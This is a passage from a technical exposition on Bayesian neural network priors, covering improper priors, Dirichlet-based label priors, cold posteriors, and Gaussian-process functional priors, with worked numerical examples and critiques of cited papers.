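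| Prior standard deviation | Posterior mean of $w$ | Marginal likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.104 |
| 10 | 1.98 | 0.039 |
| 100 | 2.00 | 0.0040 |
| 1,000 | 2.00 | 0.00040 |

As the prior widens, the posterior stabilises, but the marginal likelihood keeps falling towards zero because a wider prior puts more mass on weights that fit the data badly. Llorente, Martino and colleagues (*On the safe use of prior densities for Bayesian model selection*, 2022) conclude that a diffuse prior may be uninformative for estimating a parameter but very informative for choosing a model.

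A model that fixes $w = 0$ instead has a marginal likelihood of 0.054. The Bayes factor is about 2 to 1 for the free weight when $s = 1$, but about 14 to 1 for $w = 0$ when $s = 100$. If the two models are equally probable beforehand, $w = 0$ has a posterior probability of 93% at $s = 100$, although a conventional significance test would reject it at the 5% level. This conflict is the Jeffreys–Lindley paradox. The penalty also multiplies across weights. If the data determine each of 1,000 extra weights well, making their priors ten times wider divides the larger network's marginal likelihood by about $10^{1000}$ but hardly changes its predictions.

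Improper priors still work in one kind of comparison. Martino and Llorente point out that if several models share the same improper prior and differ only in some tuning parameter, the prior's arbitrary constant cancels from every ratio. For example, the tuning parameter could be an unknown noise variance in a model with a flat prior on $w$ and two labels, 2 and 0, both at $x = 1$. The area under the likelihood is largest at a variance of 2, the usual unbiased estimate, while maximum likelihood gives 1. The constants don't cancel between networks with different numbers of weights, because each extra weight adds its own arbitrary constant. Llorente and colleagues review special priors for that problem, some of which allow improper ingredients.

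### Can an improper posterior be useful?

Taraldsen, Tufto and Lindqvist (2018) argue in *Statistics with improper posteriors* that an improper posterior isn't necessarily a failure. They use Alfréd Rényi's 1955 theory of probability, which starts from conditional probabilities. A distribution with infinite total mass can't give a probability to every event, but it can give the probability of an event conditional on any region of finite mass. They prove that conditioning on data always produces a well-defined distribution of this kind, even when it can't be normalised.

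Their main example is a count of random events that occur at an unknown rate $\lambda$, with the improper prior $1/\lambda$. If no events occur during a time $t$, the posterior is proportional to $e^{-\lambda t}/\lambda$, which has infinite mass near zero. The observer has still learned that high rates are much less plausible. If events occur later, updating this improper posterior gives the same proper posterior as using all the data at once. On this view, an improper posterior means that more data may be needed, not that the prior was wrong.

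With a flat prior on the weight $w$ in logistic regression, the posterior after one positive example at $x = 1$ is improper, but the example still raises the probability that $w$ is positive given that $|w| < 1$ from 0.50 to 0.62. Adding a negative example at $x = 1$ makes the posterior proper, and the order of the two examples doesn't matter.

The posterior predictive distribution is an average over all the weights, and with an improper posterior that average is infinity divided by infinity. One workaround is to compute the prediction within a bounded region and let the region grow. In the logistic example this gives a definite but bad answer, because after one positive example at $x = 1$, the model predicts a positive label at every $x > 0$ with certainty. In the counting example, suppose one hour has passed without an event. Excluding rates below $10^{-6}$ per hour gives a 48% chance that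 the next thousand hours will also have no events. Excluding only rates below $10^{-100}$ gives 97%, and the chance approaches 100% as the cutoff goes to zero.

The log-uniform prior gives no single limit. After one positive example at $x = 1$, the predicted probability of another can be anything from 0.5 to 1, depending on how fast the lower and upper cut-offs widen relative to each other. If they widen at the same rate, it is 0.75.

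Taraldsen and colleagues meet a similar difficulty when testing whether a Gaussian mean is positive, with unknown variance and a single observation $x$, because both hypotheses have infinite posterior mass. One approach leads them to reject a mean of zero or below whenever $x$ is positive, whether it is 0.001 or 1,000. They leave another approach for future work.

Their theory seems to describe correctly what the data have ruled out, and the advice to collect more data is right for the counting example and for logistic regression with overlapping classes. But more data won't give a proper posterior for the improper priors people have put on network weights. It can't remove the infinite mass at zero under the log-uniform prior, or the infinite volume that rescaling creates under a flat prior on a ReLU network.

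## Priors on predicted class probabilities

A modeller who chooses a flat prior because they have no opinion about a classifier's weights may still have a firm opinion about the labels. If the labels are clean, as in CIFAR-10, they may want the network to be nearly certain about every training image. In regression, they can express this belief by setting the noise variance of a Gaussian likelihood close to zero, but the softmax likelihood has no such setting.

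Kapoor and colleagues illustrate the problem with a two-class dataset in which a few points lie among points of the other class. If the labels are noisy, those points are probably mislabelled and a simple boundary is best, but if the labels are clean, the boundary should bend around those points. A modeller who uses the same network, prior and likelihood in both cases gets the same boundary, which must be poor in at least one of them.

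### Softmax as a Dirichlet distribution

The Dirichlet distribution is a distribution over vectors of class probabilities $(p_1, \dots, p_K)$. Its density is proportional to

$$\prod_{k=1}^{K} p_k^{\alpha_k - 1},$$

where the positive numbers $\alpha_k$ are the concentrations. The mean of $p_k$ is $\alpha_k$ divided by the sum of all the concentrations. If every concentration is 1, the distribution is uniform. If they are all below 1, it favours vectors that give nearly all the probability to one or a few classes.

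For one training example with label $y$, the softmax likelihood is $p_y$. Multiplying a uniform Dirichlet over $K$ classes by $p_y$ raises the concentration of class $y$ from 1 to 2 and leaves the others at 1. Kapoor and colleagues therefore interpret the softmax likelihood as a Dirichlet with concentration 2 on the observed class. The mean probability of that class is $2/(K+1)$, or about 2% with 100 classes.

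A trained network can be far more confident than this. The calculation assumes that the weight prior makes the class probabilities uniformly distributed at each training input and independent across inputs, which no ordinary Gaussian prior does. But it shows how little a single label contributes under the standard likelihood.

There are two obvious ways to make the label count for more. One is to raise the likelihood to the power $1/T$, which changes the concentration of the observed class to $1 + 1/T$, as if the modeller had seen the same label $1/T$ times. The other is to lower all the concentrations, using a small $\alpha$ for the unobserved classes and $1 + \alpha$ for the observed one. This is the noisy Dirichlet model. The mean probabilities of the correct label are

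$$\frac{1 + 1/T}{K + 1/T} \quad\text{(tempered)}, \qquad \frac{1 + \alpha}{1 + K\alpha} \quad\text{(noisy Dirichlet)}.$$

These are equal when $T = \alpha$. With 100 classes and $T = \alpha = 0.01$, both are 50.5%.

But the distributions around this mean are very different. Under the tempered likelihood, the probability of the correct label has a standard deviation of 3.5 percentage points, so it is close to 50% for every image. Under the noisy Dirichlet, the standard deviation is 29 points, and the probability is distributed almost uniformly between 0 and 1. A modeller who believes the labels are clean needs a much smaller $\alpha$, such as $10^{-6}$, which gives a mean of 99.99%.

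### A prior built from the training inputs

The noisy Dirichlet posterior factors into the ordinary softmax likelihood and a modified prior:

$$q(w) \propto p(w) \prod_{i=1}^{n} \prod_{k=1}^{K} p_k(x_i, w)^{\alpha - 1}.$$

The extra factor depends on the training inputs $x_i$ but not on their labels. It is larger for weights that give confident predictions on the training images, whichever class they predict. With two classes and $\alpha = 0.01$, a prediction of 0.99 or 0.01 gets a factor about 24 times as large as a prediction of 0.5. The likelihood then favours the prediction that matches the label. A later section discusses whether a prior may use the inputs in this way.

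Tempering the likelihood also amounts to a change of likelihood and prior, as noted earlier, and *On Cold Posteriors of Probabilistic Neural Networks* derives both. With two classes, $\lambda = 1/T$ and $p$ for the original probability of the first class, the new likelihood and prior are

$$\frac{p^\lambda}{p^\lambda + (1-p)^\lambda} \quad\text{and}\quad p(w) \prod_{i=1}^{n} \Big( p(x_i, w)^\lambda + \big(1 - p(x_i, w)\big)^\lambda \Big).$$

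At $T = 0.1$, the sharper likelihood turns a probability of 0.6 into 0.98, and the prior factor for a prediction of 0.99 is about 460 times the factor for 0.5. This prior also depends on the inputs but not the labels. Its factors never exceed 1 when $T$ is below 1, so if $p(w)$ is proper, this prior and its posterior are proper too. The noisy Dirichlet factor has no upper limit, so the same argument doesn't apply to it.

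Kapoor and colleagues tested tempering and the noisy Dirichlet with a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet at several levels of label noise. Both beat the standard softmax at every level, and the best setting changed with the amount of noise. On Tiny ImageNet with a lot of noise, the noisy Dirichlet also clearly beat tempering. The comparison probably overstates the gains, since it shows the best of eight temperatures and six concentrations, while the standard softmax had nothing to tune. Still, it supports the idea that a modeller should be able to specify the amount of label noise.

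### Why the density cannot be copied onto the weights

For these experiments, Kapoor and colleagues replaced the Dirichlet with a Gaussian approximation, which they found much more numerically stable. Marek and colleagues later traced the instability to the prior itself. The Dirichlet is a density over class probabilities, but the formula for $q(w)$ treats it as a density over weights.

Converting a density from one variable to another preserves probability mass, not density. If a small interval of width $\Delta z$ maps to an interval of width $\Delta p$, the density over $z$ is the density over $p$ multiplied by $\Delta p / \Delta z$. For two classes, let $z$ be the log-odds, so that $p = 1/(1 + e^{-z})$. The conversion factor is then $dp/dz = p(1-p)$, which is close to $e^{-|z|}$ when $|z|$ is large. With and without this factor, the Dirichlet density behaves as follows:

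$$\text{copied:}\quad [p(1-p)]^{\alpha - 1} \approx e^{(1-\alpha)|z|}, \qquad \text{converted:}\quad [p(1-p)]^{\alpha} \approx e^{-\alpha |z|}.$$

For $\alpha = 0.01$, the copied density at $z = 10$ is about 5,000 times its value at $z = 0$, and it keeps growing with $z$. The correctly converted density at $z = 10$ is 0.92 times its value at zero. It still favours confident predictions because it falls so slowly that about 90% of its mass lies beyond $|z| = 10$, where one class has a probability above 99.99%.

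Converting a prior on class probabilities into a density over logits is routine, and *Fast Predictive Uncertainty for Classification with Bayesian Deep Networks* (2020) does this for a Dirichlet. Converting it into a density over a network's weights is much harder, because the usual change-of-variables formula requires a one-to-one mapping and many weight settings give the same predictions. Marek and colleagues note that neither they nor Kapoor's group computed the change-of-variables correction. They looked instead for a prior that works when applied directly to the weights.

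To demonstrate the divergence, they trained a ResNet20 on CIFAR-10 and varied only one bias in its output layer. The Dirichlet density grew without limit as the bias moved in either direction, and so did its product with the likelihood. With $K$ equally common classes, this product grows in both directions whenever $\alpha$ is below $1 - 1/K$, which is 0.9 for ten classes. By the test in the previous section, a flat prior on that bias then gives an improper posterior. Both groups observed that the weights diverge during sampling or even ordinary training.

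### Does a Gaussian prior on the weights repair it?

The formula for $q(w)$ also contains the weight prior $p(w)$, usually a Gaussian. A Gaussian density falls like $e^{-w^2/2\sigma^2}$, faster than $e^{(1-\alpha)|w|}$ grows, but whether it guarantees a proper prior depends on how quickly the logits grow with the weights.

In a ReLU network without biases or normalisation, multiplying every weight by $r$ multiplies the logits by $r^L$, where $L$ is the number of layers of weights. The log of the Dirichlet factor then grows like $r^L$, while the Gaussian penalty is proportional to $r^2$. The table shows this for networks with one unit per layer, one training input at $x = 1$, $\alpha = 0.01$ and a Gaussian prior of variance 1. All the weights equal $c$, so the log-odds are $c^L$. Each entry is the product of the Gaussian density and the Dirichlet factor, relative to that product when all the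 weights are zero.

| Value of every weight | One layer | Two layers | Three layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.77 | 0.47 | 0.28 |
| 3 | 0.060 | 0.23 | 140,000 |
| 5 | 0.00014 | 0.20 | $7 \times 10^{36}$ |

With one layer, the logit is linear in the weight, so the Gaussian's $r^2$ term outgrows it and the prior is proper. With two layers, both terms grow like $r^2$, so whether the prior is proper depends on the variance. In the two-layer example, it is proper only if the variance is below about 1.01, and with 1,000 training inputs at $x = 1$ the limit falls to about 0.001. With three or more layers, the prior is improper at any variance, because $r^3$ eventually exceeds any multiple of $r^2$. The growth is similar for all nearby directions in weight space, so the integral is infinite. As with flat priors, conditioning on the labels doesn't make the integral finite if the network can fit them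 all.

This contradicts a footnote in which Marek and colleagues say that combining a Normal prior with any other prior, even an improper one, gives a proper prior. A counterexample is the improper density $e^{w^2}$, whose product with a standard Normal density is proportional to $e^{w^2/2}$. The proof in their appendix is correct, but it assumes that the extra density never exceeds some constant $B$, so the integral of the product can't exceed $B$ either. The proof therefore covers the bounded priors they recommend but not the original Dirichlet.

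Networks that normalise every hidden layer largely avoid the problem, since rescaling the hidden weights then has no effect on the logits, which grow roughly linearly with the output weights. But a proper posterior may still be absurd. In the earlier model, the log-odds are one number $w$, the same for all inputs, with a standard Gaussian prior. With 900 positive labels out of 1,000, the ordinary posterior gives a positive label a probability of about 90%. Adding the copied Dirichlet factor with $\alpha = 0.01$ moves the most probable $w$ to about 890, which gives a negative label a probability of around $e^{-890}$, although a tenth of the labels are negative. This happens because the factor enters once for every training input, and all 1,000 copies push $w$ in the same direction.

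### The Gaussian approximation and its hidden likelihood

The approximation that Kapoor's group used comes from Milios, Camoriano and colleagues (2018), in *Dirichlet-based Gaussian Processes for Large-scale Calibrated Classification*, who wanted Gaussian process classification to be as fast as regression. Their method turns each label into a set of regression targets:

1. Give the observed class a concentration of $1 + \alpha$ and every other class a concentration of $\alpha$.
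2. Use the fact that a Dirichlet sample is a set of independent Gamma variables, one per class with shape $\alpha_k$, divided by their sum.
3. Replace each Gamma variable with a log-normal variable of the same mean and variance.
4. Take logarithms. Each logit now has a Gaussian target with variance and mean

$$\sigma_k^2 = \log\left(\frac{1}{\alpha_k} + 1\right), \qquad \mu_k = \log \alpha_k - \frac{\sigma_k^2}{2}.$$

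At $\alpha = 0.01$, the observed class has a target of $-0.33$ with a standard deviation of 0.83, and every other class has a target of $-6.9$ with a standard deviation of 2.1. Since the noise is Gaussian, the exact regression formulas apply. On nine datasets with between about 11,000 and 4 million training examples, the method's accuracy tended to fall between that of a standard Gaussian process classifier and plain regression on the labels. Its predictions were well calibrated without later adjustment, and it took a fraction of the classifier's training time.

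Implementations should use the formula from Milios and colleagues, because both later papers print it differently. Kapoor and colleagues give the concentrations as $1 + \alpha$ for the observed class and 1 for the others. At $\alpha = 0.01$ the two target logits would differ by only 0.012, and the label would carry almost no information. This must be a misprint, since their own definition of the noisy Dirichlet has the correct concentrations. Marek and colleagues print the expression for the variance as the standard deviation, which at the same $\alpha$ would make the standard deviation for the unobserved classes 4.6 instead of 2.1.

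The log-normal approximation can also be far off for small concentrations, where Milios and colleagues concede that it is not perfect. The logarithm of a Gamma variable with shape 0.01 has a mean of about $-101$ and a standard deviation of 100, whereas the approximation uses $-6.9$ and 2.1. Both put the probability of the unobserved class near zero, but on the logit scale the approximation replaces an extremely wide distribution with a much narrower one, which is probably why it is so much easier to sample.

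The Gaussian also replaces the combined prior and likelihood. Marek and colleagues separated the two by using the same Gaussian for every class as the prior and treating the remainder as the likelihood. The remainder is a quadratic function of the observed class's logit. With the numbers above, it peaks at a logit of about 0.8 and is about 50,000 times lower at a logit of 5. The true softmax likelihood, by contrast, never falls as the correct class's logit rises. The quadratic term is also not a probability distribution over classes, the same objection critics raise against cold likelihoods.

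They then tested the parts separately with a ResNet20 on CIFAR-10, using data augmentation. The full approximation matched the accuracy of a cold posterior, but neither the implied prior with the ordinary softmax likelihood nor the quadratic likelihood alone did. Kapoor's group had described the noisy Dirichlet as a way to get the benefits of cooling with a valid likelihood, but their experiments do not establish this because they relied on the approximation. Changing only the prior could still have worked, and Marek and colleagues tried two ways of doing it.

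### Clipping the density

Their first prior, called DirClip, stops rewarding small probabilities once they fall below a fixed limit. Its log-density for one input is

$$\sum_{k=1}^{K} (\alpha - 1) \max(\log p_k, v),$$

with a clipping value $v$ such as $-10$ or $-50$. The density is now bounded, so a Gaussian weight prior does guarantee a proper posterior, at any depth.

At $\alpha = 1$ the prior has no effect, and the ResNet20 reached about 88% accuracy on its training images and 89% on the test images. Lowering $\alpha$, with the ordinary softmax likelihood and $T = 1$, raised these figures to 99% and almost 94%, nearly as good as the cold posterior. This is good evidence that a prior alone can provide most of the accuracy gained by cooling, though only for one network and one dataset. Sampling took about 750 TPU-core-days, which ruled out testing others.

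However, when sampling began from random weights, accuracy collapsed to 10% for $\alpha$ below 0.8. The cause is the direction of the gradient. Suppose the network is confident in a wrong class. The likelihood pushes the correct logit up, but the prior has no information about which class is correct and pushes up whichever logit is already highest. Before clipping takes effect, the gradient on the correct logit is $\alpha$ and the gradient on the wrong one is $(1 - \alpha)(K - 1) - 1$. For ten classes and $\alpha = 0.5$ these are 0.5 and 3.5, so each step makes the mistake worse. The correct class is certain to gain only if

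$$\alpha > \frac{K - 2}{K}.$$

The threshold is 0.8 for ten classes and 0.98 for a hundred, and the prior has no effect at $\alpha = 1$, so the method becomes harder to use as the number of classes grows. In a three-class illustration, about 30% of randomly placed starting points moved towards a wrong class, although only 1% of the distribution's mass was in the half of the triangle nearest the wrong classes. The failure comes from the sampler's local steps, not from the distribution it is trying to sample.

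Marek and colleagues were able to use smaller values of $\alpha$ by starting the sampler from a network that already classified every training image correctly. This required very small learning rates and up to 50,000 passes through the data per sample. To check whether the sampler had stayed near its starting point, they compared its predicted log-probabilities with those of a run started from random weights, and the two distributions were similar.

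The clipping value matters in practice because almost 90% of the log-probabilities that DirClip samples gave on the training images were below it, whether it was $-10$ or $-50$. With ten classes, that means nearly every wrong class on nearly every image. On almost 10% of test images, DirClip samples gave the correct class a log-probability below $-10$, which samples from the cold posterior never did.

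Such errors greatly lower the log-likelihood when the final prediction averages only a few samples. If all eight samples give the correct class a probability of $e^{-50}$, the log-likelihood for that image is $-50$, but if one sample in 200 gives it 0.5, the log-likelihood is about $-6$. The cold posterior's test likelihood levelled off after about 20 samples, while DirClip needed about 200 to reach a similar value. The true DirClip posterior may therefore predict well, but approximating it takes roughly ten times as many samples.

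### A prior on confidence itself

Part of the trouble is that a Dirichlet with small concentrations favors small probabilities, even in predictions that are not confident. With three classes and $\alpha = 0.01$, a prediction that splits its probability evenly between two classes and gives the third a probability of one in a million has about 370 times the density of a prediction of 98%, 1% and 1%. Marek and colleagues compared networks on a plane through three trained ResNet20s and found that the DirClip posterior density was highest for a network with 10% training accuracy.

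Their second prior rewards the largest class probability directly:

$$\Big(\max_k p_k\Big)^{1/T - 1}.$$

This factor never exceeds 1, so with a proper weight prior the posterior is proper. When the network's most probable class is also the label, multiplying the factor by the softmax likelihood gives exactly $p_y^{1/T}$, the cold likelihood. Marek and colleagues prove that the two also converge as $T$ goes to zero. That limit alone is weak evidence that they are similar, since both become a spike at $p_y = 1$. The exact agreement on correctly classified examples is more informative, and it means that a cold posterior and this "confidence posterior" have the same curvature at any mode with 100% training accuracy.

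They differ for a misclassified example, which makes the prior almost impossible to sample. With two classes and $p_y$ below 0.5, the product is $(1 - p_y)^{1/T - 1}\, p_y$, which has a local maximum at $p_y = T$. At $T = 0.01$, the product is 0.0037 at this maximum and 1 at $p_y = 1$, but it drops to about $10^{-30}$ between them, at $p_y = 0.5$. A sampler that starts on the wrong side has almost no chance of crossing, and every training image adds another such local maximum. At a temperature of $3 \times 10^{-7}$, Marek and colleagues estimate that more than 99.9999% of the mass is on the correct side, but up to half of all runs could end on the wrong one.

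They conclude that cooling remains the practical choice and offer the confidence prior as a justification. The other justification, from *On Cold Posteriors of Probabilistic Neural Networks*, has the advantage of reproducing the tempered posterior exactly at every temperature, but it has to change the likelihood as well as the prior. Under both justifications, cooling the likelihood amounts to a belief that the training images have clear labels.

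### Inputs outside the training set

These priors all apply only at the training inputs. Kapoor and colleagues intended this, because trusting the training labels is no reason to expect confident predictions at every possible input. The network can still be confident at other inputs, since its predictions there depend on the architecture, the weight prior and which weights suit the training inputs.

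A prior that encourages confidence on the training data can make the model more confident almost everywhere. In a model with log-odds $z = wx$, suppose the prior pushes the log-odds at a training input $x = 1$ to 10, so that $w = 10$. The log-odds at $x = 3$ are then 30, although the modeller expressed no belief about that input. At $x = -1$ they are $-10$, so the model predicts the opposite class with equal confidence.

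*Function-Space Regularization for Deep Bayesian Classification* (Lin, Watson and colleagues, 2023) also places a Dirichlet prior on the predictions, mainly to prevent overconfidence. The method runs an input through several sampled networks, fits a Dirichlet to the resulting class probabilities, and penalises the KL divergence between this fitted Dirichlet and the prior, which is usually uniform. Both distributions are over class probabilities, so the method doesn't need to convert a density over predictions into one over weights. The penalty can also cover unlabelled inputs outside the training set.

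They trained networks on upright MNIST digits and tested them on digits rotated by up to 180 degrees. Compared with ordinary training, the method left the error rate unchanged but improved the likelihood as the rotation increased. Also applying the prior to rotated copies of the training images improved the likelihood further. On CIFAR-10 images with noise, blur and other damage, the method again clearly improved the likelihood, but it often slightly reduced performance on undamaged images.

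The gains were smaller on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, and appeared only for badly damaged images. Lin and colleagues attribute this to the uniform prior, which regularises more strongly when there are more classes. The largest class probability in a draw from a uniform Dirichlet averages 29% with ten classes but only 5% with a hundred. With many classes, a uniform prior over class probabilities is therefore a strong belief that predictions should be unconfident, even though it may look neutral.

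Another family of methods needs no distribution over weights. It trains a single network to output the concentrations of a Dirichlet for each input, and treats a small total concentration as a sign of epistemic uncertainty. *Uncertainty Estimation by Density Aware Evidential Deep Learning* (2024) interprets the concentrations as a prior plus pseudo-counts of labels that the network supplies. Most such methods correspond to a uniform prior, with every prior concentration equal to 1. With 100 classes and a count of 100 for one of them and 0 for the others, the predicted probability of that class is $101/200$, or 50.5% again, for the same reason as in the tempered softmax.

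That paper's method instead sets the prior concentrations to zero, which makes the prior improper, and the prediction in the same example would be close to 100%. The improper prior causes no problems here as long as every count is positive, because the resulting Dirichlet is then a proper distribution over class probabilities and the method doesn't require integrating over weights.

These methods also differ in how they produce uncertainty about novel inputs. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), a survey, contrasts prior networks, which train on examples of novel inputs, with posterior networks, which estimate how common an input's internal features are in the training data. *Knowledge from Uncertainty in Evidential Deep Learning* (2023) describes a prior network's training target as a Dirichlet concentrated on the correct class for training inputs and a flat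 one for novel inputs. This target specifies the prediction for novel inputs, which the noisy Dirichlet leaves open. But nobody has samples of every kind of novel input, so researchers usually use a different real dataset as a substitute, and the network may still be overconfident on inputs that resemble neither dataset.

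## Priors on functions, enforced at chosen inputs

A Dirichlet prior on the training predictions doesn't constrain predictions at other inputs or relate one prediction to another. Often we want a prior to express such a relation, for example that the risk of a disease changes smoothly with age or that a measurement repeats every year. A Gaussian process can express these beliefs for all inputs at once, and several methods transfer them to a network. In practice, these methods enforce the beliefs only at a finite set of inputs, called measurement points or, in some papers, context points.

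### Writing a belief as a kernel

The usual starting point is the squared-exponential kernel,

$$k(x, x') = \alpha^2 \exp\left(-\frac{(x - x')^2}{\ell^2}\right).$$

The amplitude $\alpha$ is the standard deviation of the function at any one input, and the lengthscale $\ell$ sets how far apart two inputs must be before their outputs are nearly unrelated. A doctor modelling how the log-odds of a disease vary with age might choose $\alpha = 1.5$ and $\ell = 30$ years. At any given age, about 95% of draws then give a patient a probability between 5% and 95%. The correlation between log-odds is 0.89 for ages ten years apart and 0.02 for ages sixty years apart. The careless weight prior in the earlier age example gave a standard deviation of 57 at age 80.

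Other kernels encode other beliefs about the function. The kernel $\exp(-2\sin^2(\pi(x - x')/p)/\ell^2)$ gives function values at inputs exactly $p$ apart a correlation of 1, so every draw repeats with period $p$. The Matérn-1/2 kernel, $\exp(-|x - x'|/\ell)$, produces continuous but jagged functions. Adding two kernels gives a prior on the sum of two independent functions, such as a slow trend plus a yearly cycle.

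A modeller could use the Gaussian process itself, but a network scales better to large datasets and can learn its own features.

### What the measurement points decide

Consider a network with one unit that switches on at $x = 2$:

$$f(x) = v \max(0, x - 2).$$

Suppose that all the training inputs lie below 2. The labels then give no information about $v$, so the prior alone determines the predictions above 2. Let the target be a Gaussian process with $\alpha = 1$ and $\ell = 1$, which has a standard deviation of 1 everywhere. We give $v$ a Gaussian prior with mean 0 and choose its standard deviation so that the network's outputs match the Gaussian process as closely as possible in 2-Wasserstein distance (explained below) at the measurement points.

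| Measurement points above 2 | Std. dev. of $v$ | Of $f(3)$ | Of $f(10)$ | Of $f(20)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Undetermined | Undetermined | Undetermined | Undetermined |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 8 | 18 |
| 10 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 1 | 2.25 |
| 3 and 10 | 0.124 | 0.124 | 0.99 | 2.23 |

Measurement points below 2 have no effect on $v$ because the unit outputs zero there. A single point above 2 enforces the belief only at that input. With two such points, this network can't have a standard deviation of 1 at both, so the match is a compromise. A larger network could match the Gaussian process at many more points, but its behaviour far beyond the last of them would still come from the architecture.

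With one or two input dimensions, a grid can cover the whole region of interest. For images, even ten values per dimension would give far too many points, so researchers instead use training inputs, uniformly random inputs, images from other datasets, or training inputs with added noise (as in noise-contrastive priors, described in a later section).

### Tuning the weight prior to match

Tran, Rossi and colleagues (2020), in *All You Need is a Good Functional Prior for Bayesian Deep Learning*, keep an ordinary prior on the weights and adjust its parameters $\psi$, such as one weight variance and one bias variance per layer, until the network's outputs resemble draws from the Gaussian process. They measure resemblance with the 1-Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest average distance that probability mass has to travel to turn one distribution into the other. It has an equivalent form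 that needs only samples:

$$\min_{\psi}\, \max_{\phi}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{\text{GP}}\big[\phi(\mathbf{f})\big] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{network}}\big[\phi(\mathbf{f})\big],$$

where $\mathbf{f}$ is the vector of function values at the measurement points and $\phi$ ranges over functions whose slope never exceeds 1. A small auxiliary network plays the part of $\phi$. The procedure is:

1. Draw a set of measurement points. For the regression datasets, Tran and colleagues used 100, of which 70% were training inputs and 30% were uniformly random.
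2. Draw functions (128 in those experiments) from the Gaussian process and from the network's current prior, and evaluate them at the points.
3. Train the auxiliary network, typically for 200 steps, to give the two sets of functions different average scores, with a penalty that keeps its slope near 1.
4. Take one step on $\psi$ to shrink the difference, and return to step 1.
5. When the distance stops falling, freeze $\psi$ and sample the posterior as usual.

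Because step 5 is ordinary inference with an ordinary weight prior, any posterior approximation will work. The target also doesn't need a density, so Tran and colleagues usually drew the amplitude and lengthscale from log-normal distributions instead of fixing them.

They first tested the method on 64 noisy points from a one-dimensional function, with a gap in the data. A three-layer network with standard weight priors was overconfident in the gap, while the matched priors kept a sensible spread there. The largest experiment was on CIFAR-10, without data augmentation. It compared matched priors with a fixed $\mathcal{N}(0, 1)$ prior and a fixed hierarchical prior, which draws each layer's variance from an inverse-gamma distribution. The test accuracies, in per cent, were:

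| Network | Fixed Gaussian | Fixed Gaussian, cooled | Matched Gaussian | Fixed hierarchical | Matched hierarchical | Deep ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet5 | 74.7 | 74.1 | 75.2 | 75.2 | 76.5 | 71.1 |
| PreResNet20 | 85.3 | 87.7 | 86.9 | 87.3 | 88.2 | 87.8 |
| VGG16 | 81.5 | 82.3 | 83.3 | 86.0 | 87.0 | 82.0 |

Matching helped in every case, by between 0.5 and 1.9 points. But on all three networks, switching from the fixed Gaussian to the fixed hierarchical prior helped more than matching the Gaussian to a Gaussian process. On the PreResNet20, cooling the posterior under the fixed Gaussian also beat matching. The $\mathcal{N}(0, 1)$ baseline was not tuned, so some of the gain may come from a better scale. Tran and colleagues concede that their choice of a Gaussian process target is essentially heuristic. For photographs, it is hard to say what belief a squared-exponential kernel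 on raw pixels expresses.

The computation grows with the cube of the number of measurement points, because drawing from a Gaussian process requires factorising its covariance matrix. This is why the CIFAR-10 runs used only 32 points at a time. The computation doesn't depend on the size of the dataset. For a network with one hidden layer, Tran and colleagues compared the method with cross-validating four prior variances on a grid of 6,561 combinations. Cross-validation found marginally better settings but took more than a day on 512 processor cores, whereas the matching could run on a four-core laptop.

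### Learning the activation, or writing the density directly

One variance per layer leaves little room to imitate an arbitrary kernel. Sendera, Sorkhei and Kuśmierczyk (2025), in *Hi-fi functional priors by learning activations*, add flexibility by learning the activation function as well. For a network with one wide hidden layer the outputs are nearly Gaussian, and the activation determines the kernel, as in the infinite-width formula given earlier. They represent the activation by a tiny network with five units and adjust it together with the weight variances. Since both distributions are approximately Gaussian, the squared 2-Wasserstein distance has a closed form,

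$$\lVert \mu_1 - \mu_2 \rVert^2 + \operatorname{Tr}\Big(\Sigma_1 + \Sigma_2 - 2\big(\Sigma_1^{1/2} \Sigma_2 \Sigma_1^{1/2}\big)^{1/2}\Big),$$

and the method no longer needs an auxiliary network.

On the one-dimensional problem from Tran and colleagues, the learned activation gave a prior closer to the target than Tran's three versions did, with a 2-Wasserstein distance of 7.2 compared with 7.6 to 8.4. Its posterior was worse, at 10.9 compared with 5.8 to 7.0, and it was the worst of the four on every other measure in the table, although Sendera and colleagues describe their results as the same or better. A closer match between priors therefore doesn't guarantee a closer match between posteriors, at least with the sampling they used. In a second test, on two-dimensional classification, the learned activation did give a posterior mean closer to the Gaussian process's than an analytically derived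 activation did.

Alberts and Bilionis (2026), in *Bayesian neural networks with interpretable priors from Mercer kernels*, skip the matching and write a density over the weights. Mercer's theorem splits a kernel into eigenfunctions $\phi_n$ with eigenvalues $\lambda_n$, so that $k(s, t) = \sum_n \lambda_n \phi_n(s) \phi_n(t)$. The prior penalises a network $f_w$ for the amount of each eigenfunction it contains:

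$$p(w) \propto \exp\left(-\frac{1}{2} \sum_{n} \frac{1}{\lambda_n} \Big(\int f_w(t)\, \phi_n(t)\, dt\Big)^2\right).$$

For the Brownian bridge, a random path fixed at zero at both ends of the interval from 0 to 1, the eigenfunctions are sine waves and $\lambda_n = 1/(n\pi)^2$. In a random draw, the first wave's coefficient has a standard deviation of 0.32 and the tenth's has 0.032, so large, fast oscillations are rare. At each step, the sampler estimates the sum from random eigenfunctions and the integrals from random inputs. It needs two separate batches of inputs for each squared integral, because squaring a single noisy estimate would bias the result upwards.

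The computation per step grows only linearly with the number of weights, but the sampler needs many steps to produce an independent sample. In the paper's compute-heavy scenario, with 2,500 weights, 100 eigenfunctions, 10,000 inputs and 10,000 steps per independent sample, one sample takes about $2.5 \times 10^{13}$ operations. The method also needs a kernel whose eigenfunctions are easy to compute. For the squared-exponential kernel, the computation became unstable after roughly 100 terms.

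Alberts and Bilionis call this a proper density, but in general it isn't one. Suppose the network has one hidden layer of tanh units and the sum is cut off after a finite number of terms, as they do in practice. If every output weight lies between −1 and 1, the network's output is bounded whatever the hidden weights are, so the density stays above a positive constant while the hidden weights range over an infinite volume. By the test in the section on improper priors, the integral is infinite, and it remains infinite after multiplying by the likelihood of labels with Gaussian noise. The formula treats a density over functions as a density over weights, which is also the flaw in the copied Dirichlet density. Multiplying it by a wide Gaussian on the weights would make it proper.

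### Putting the function prior into the training objective

Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Functional Variational Bayesian Neural Networks*, do without a weight prior altogether. They adapt the ELBO, the lower bound on the marginal likelihood from the section on weight priors, so that its KL term compares two distributions over functions. The approximate posterior $q$ is still a network with random weights, but the prior $p$ is the Gaussian process. At each training step they maximise

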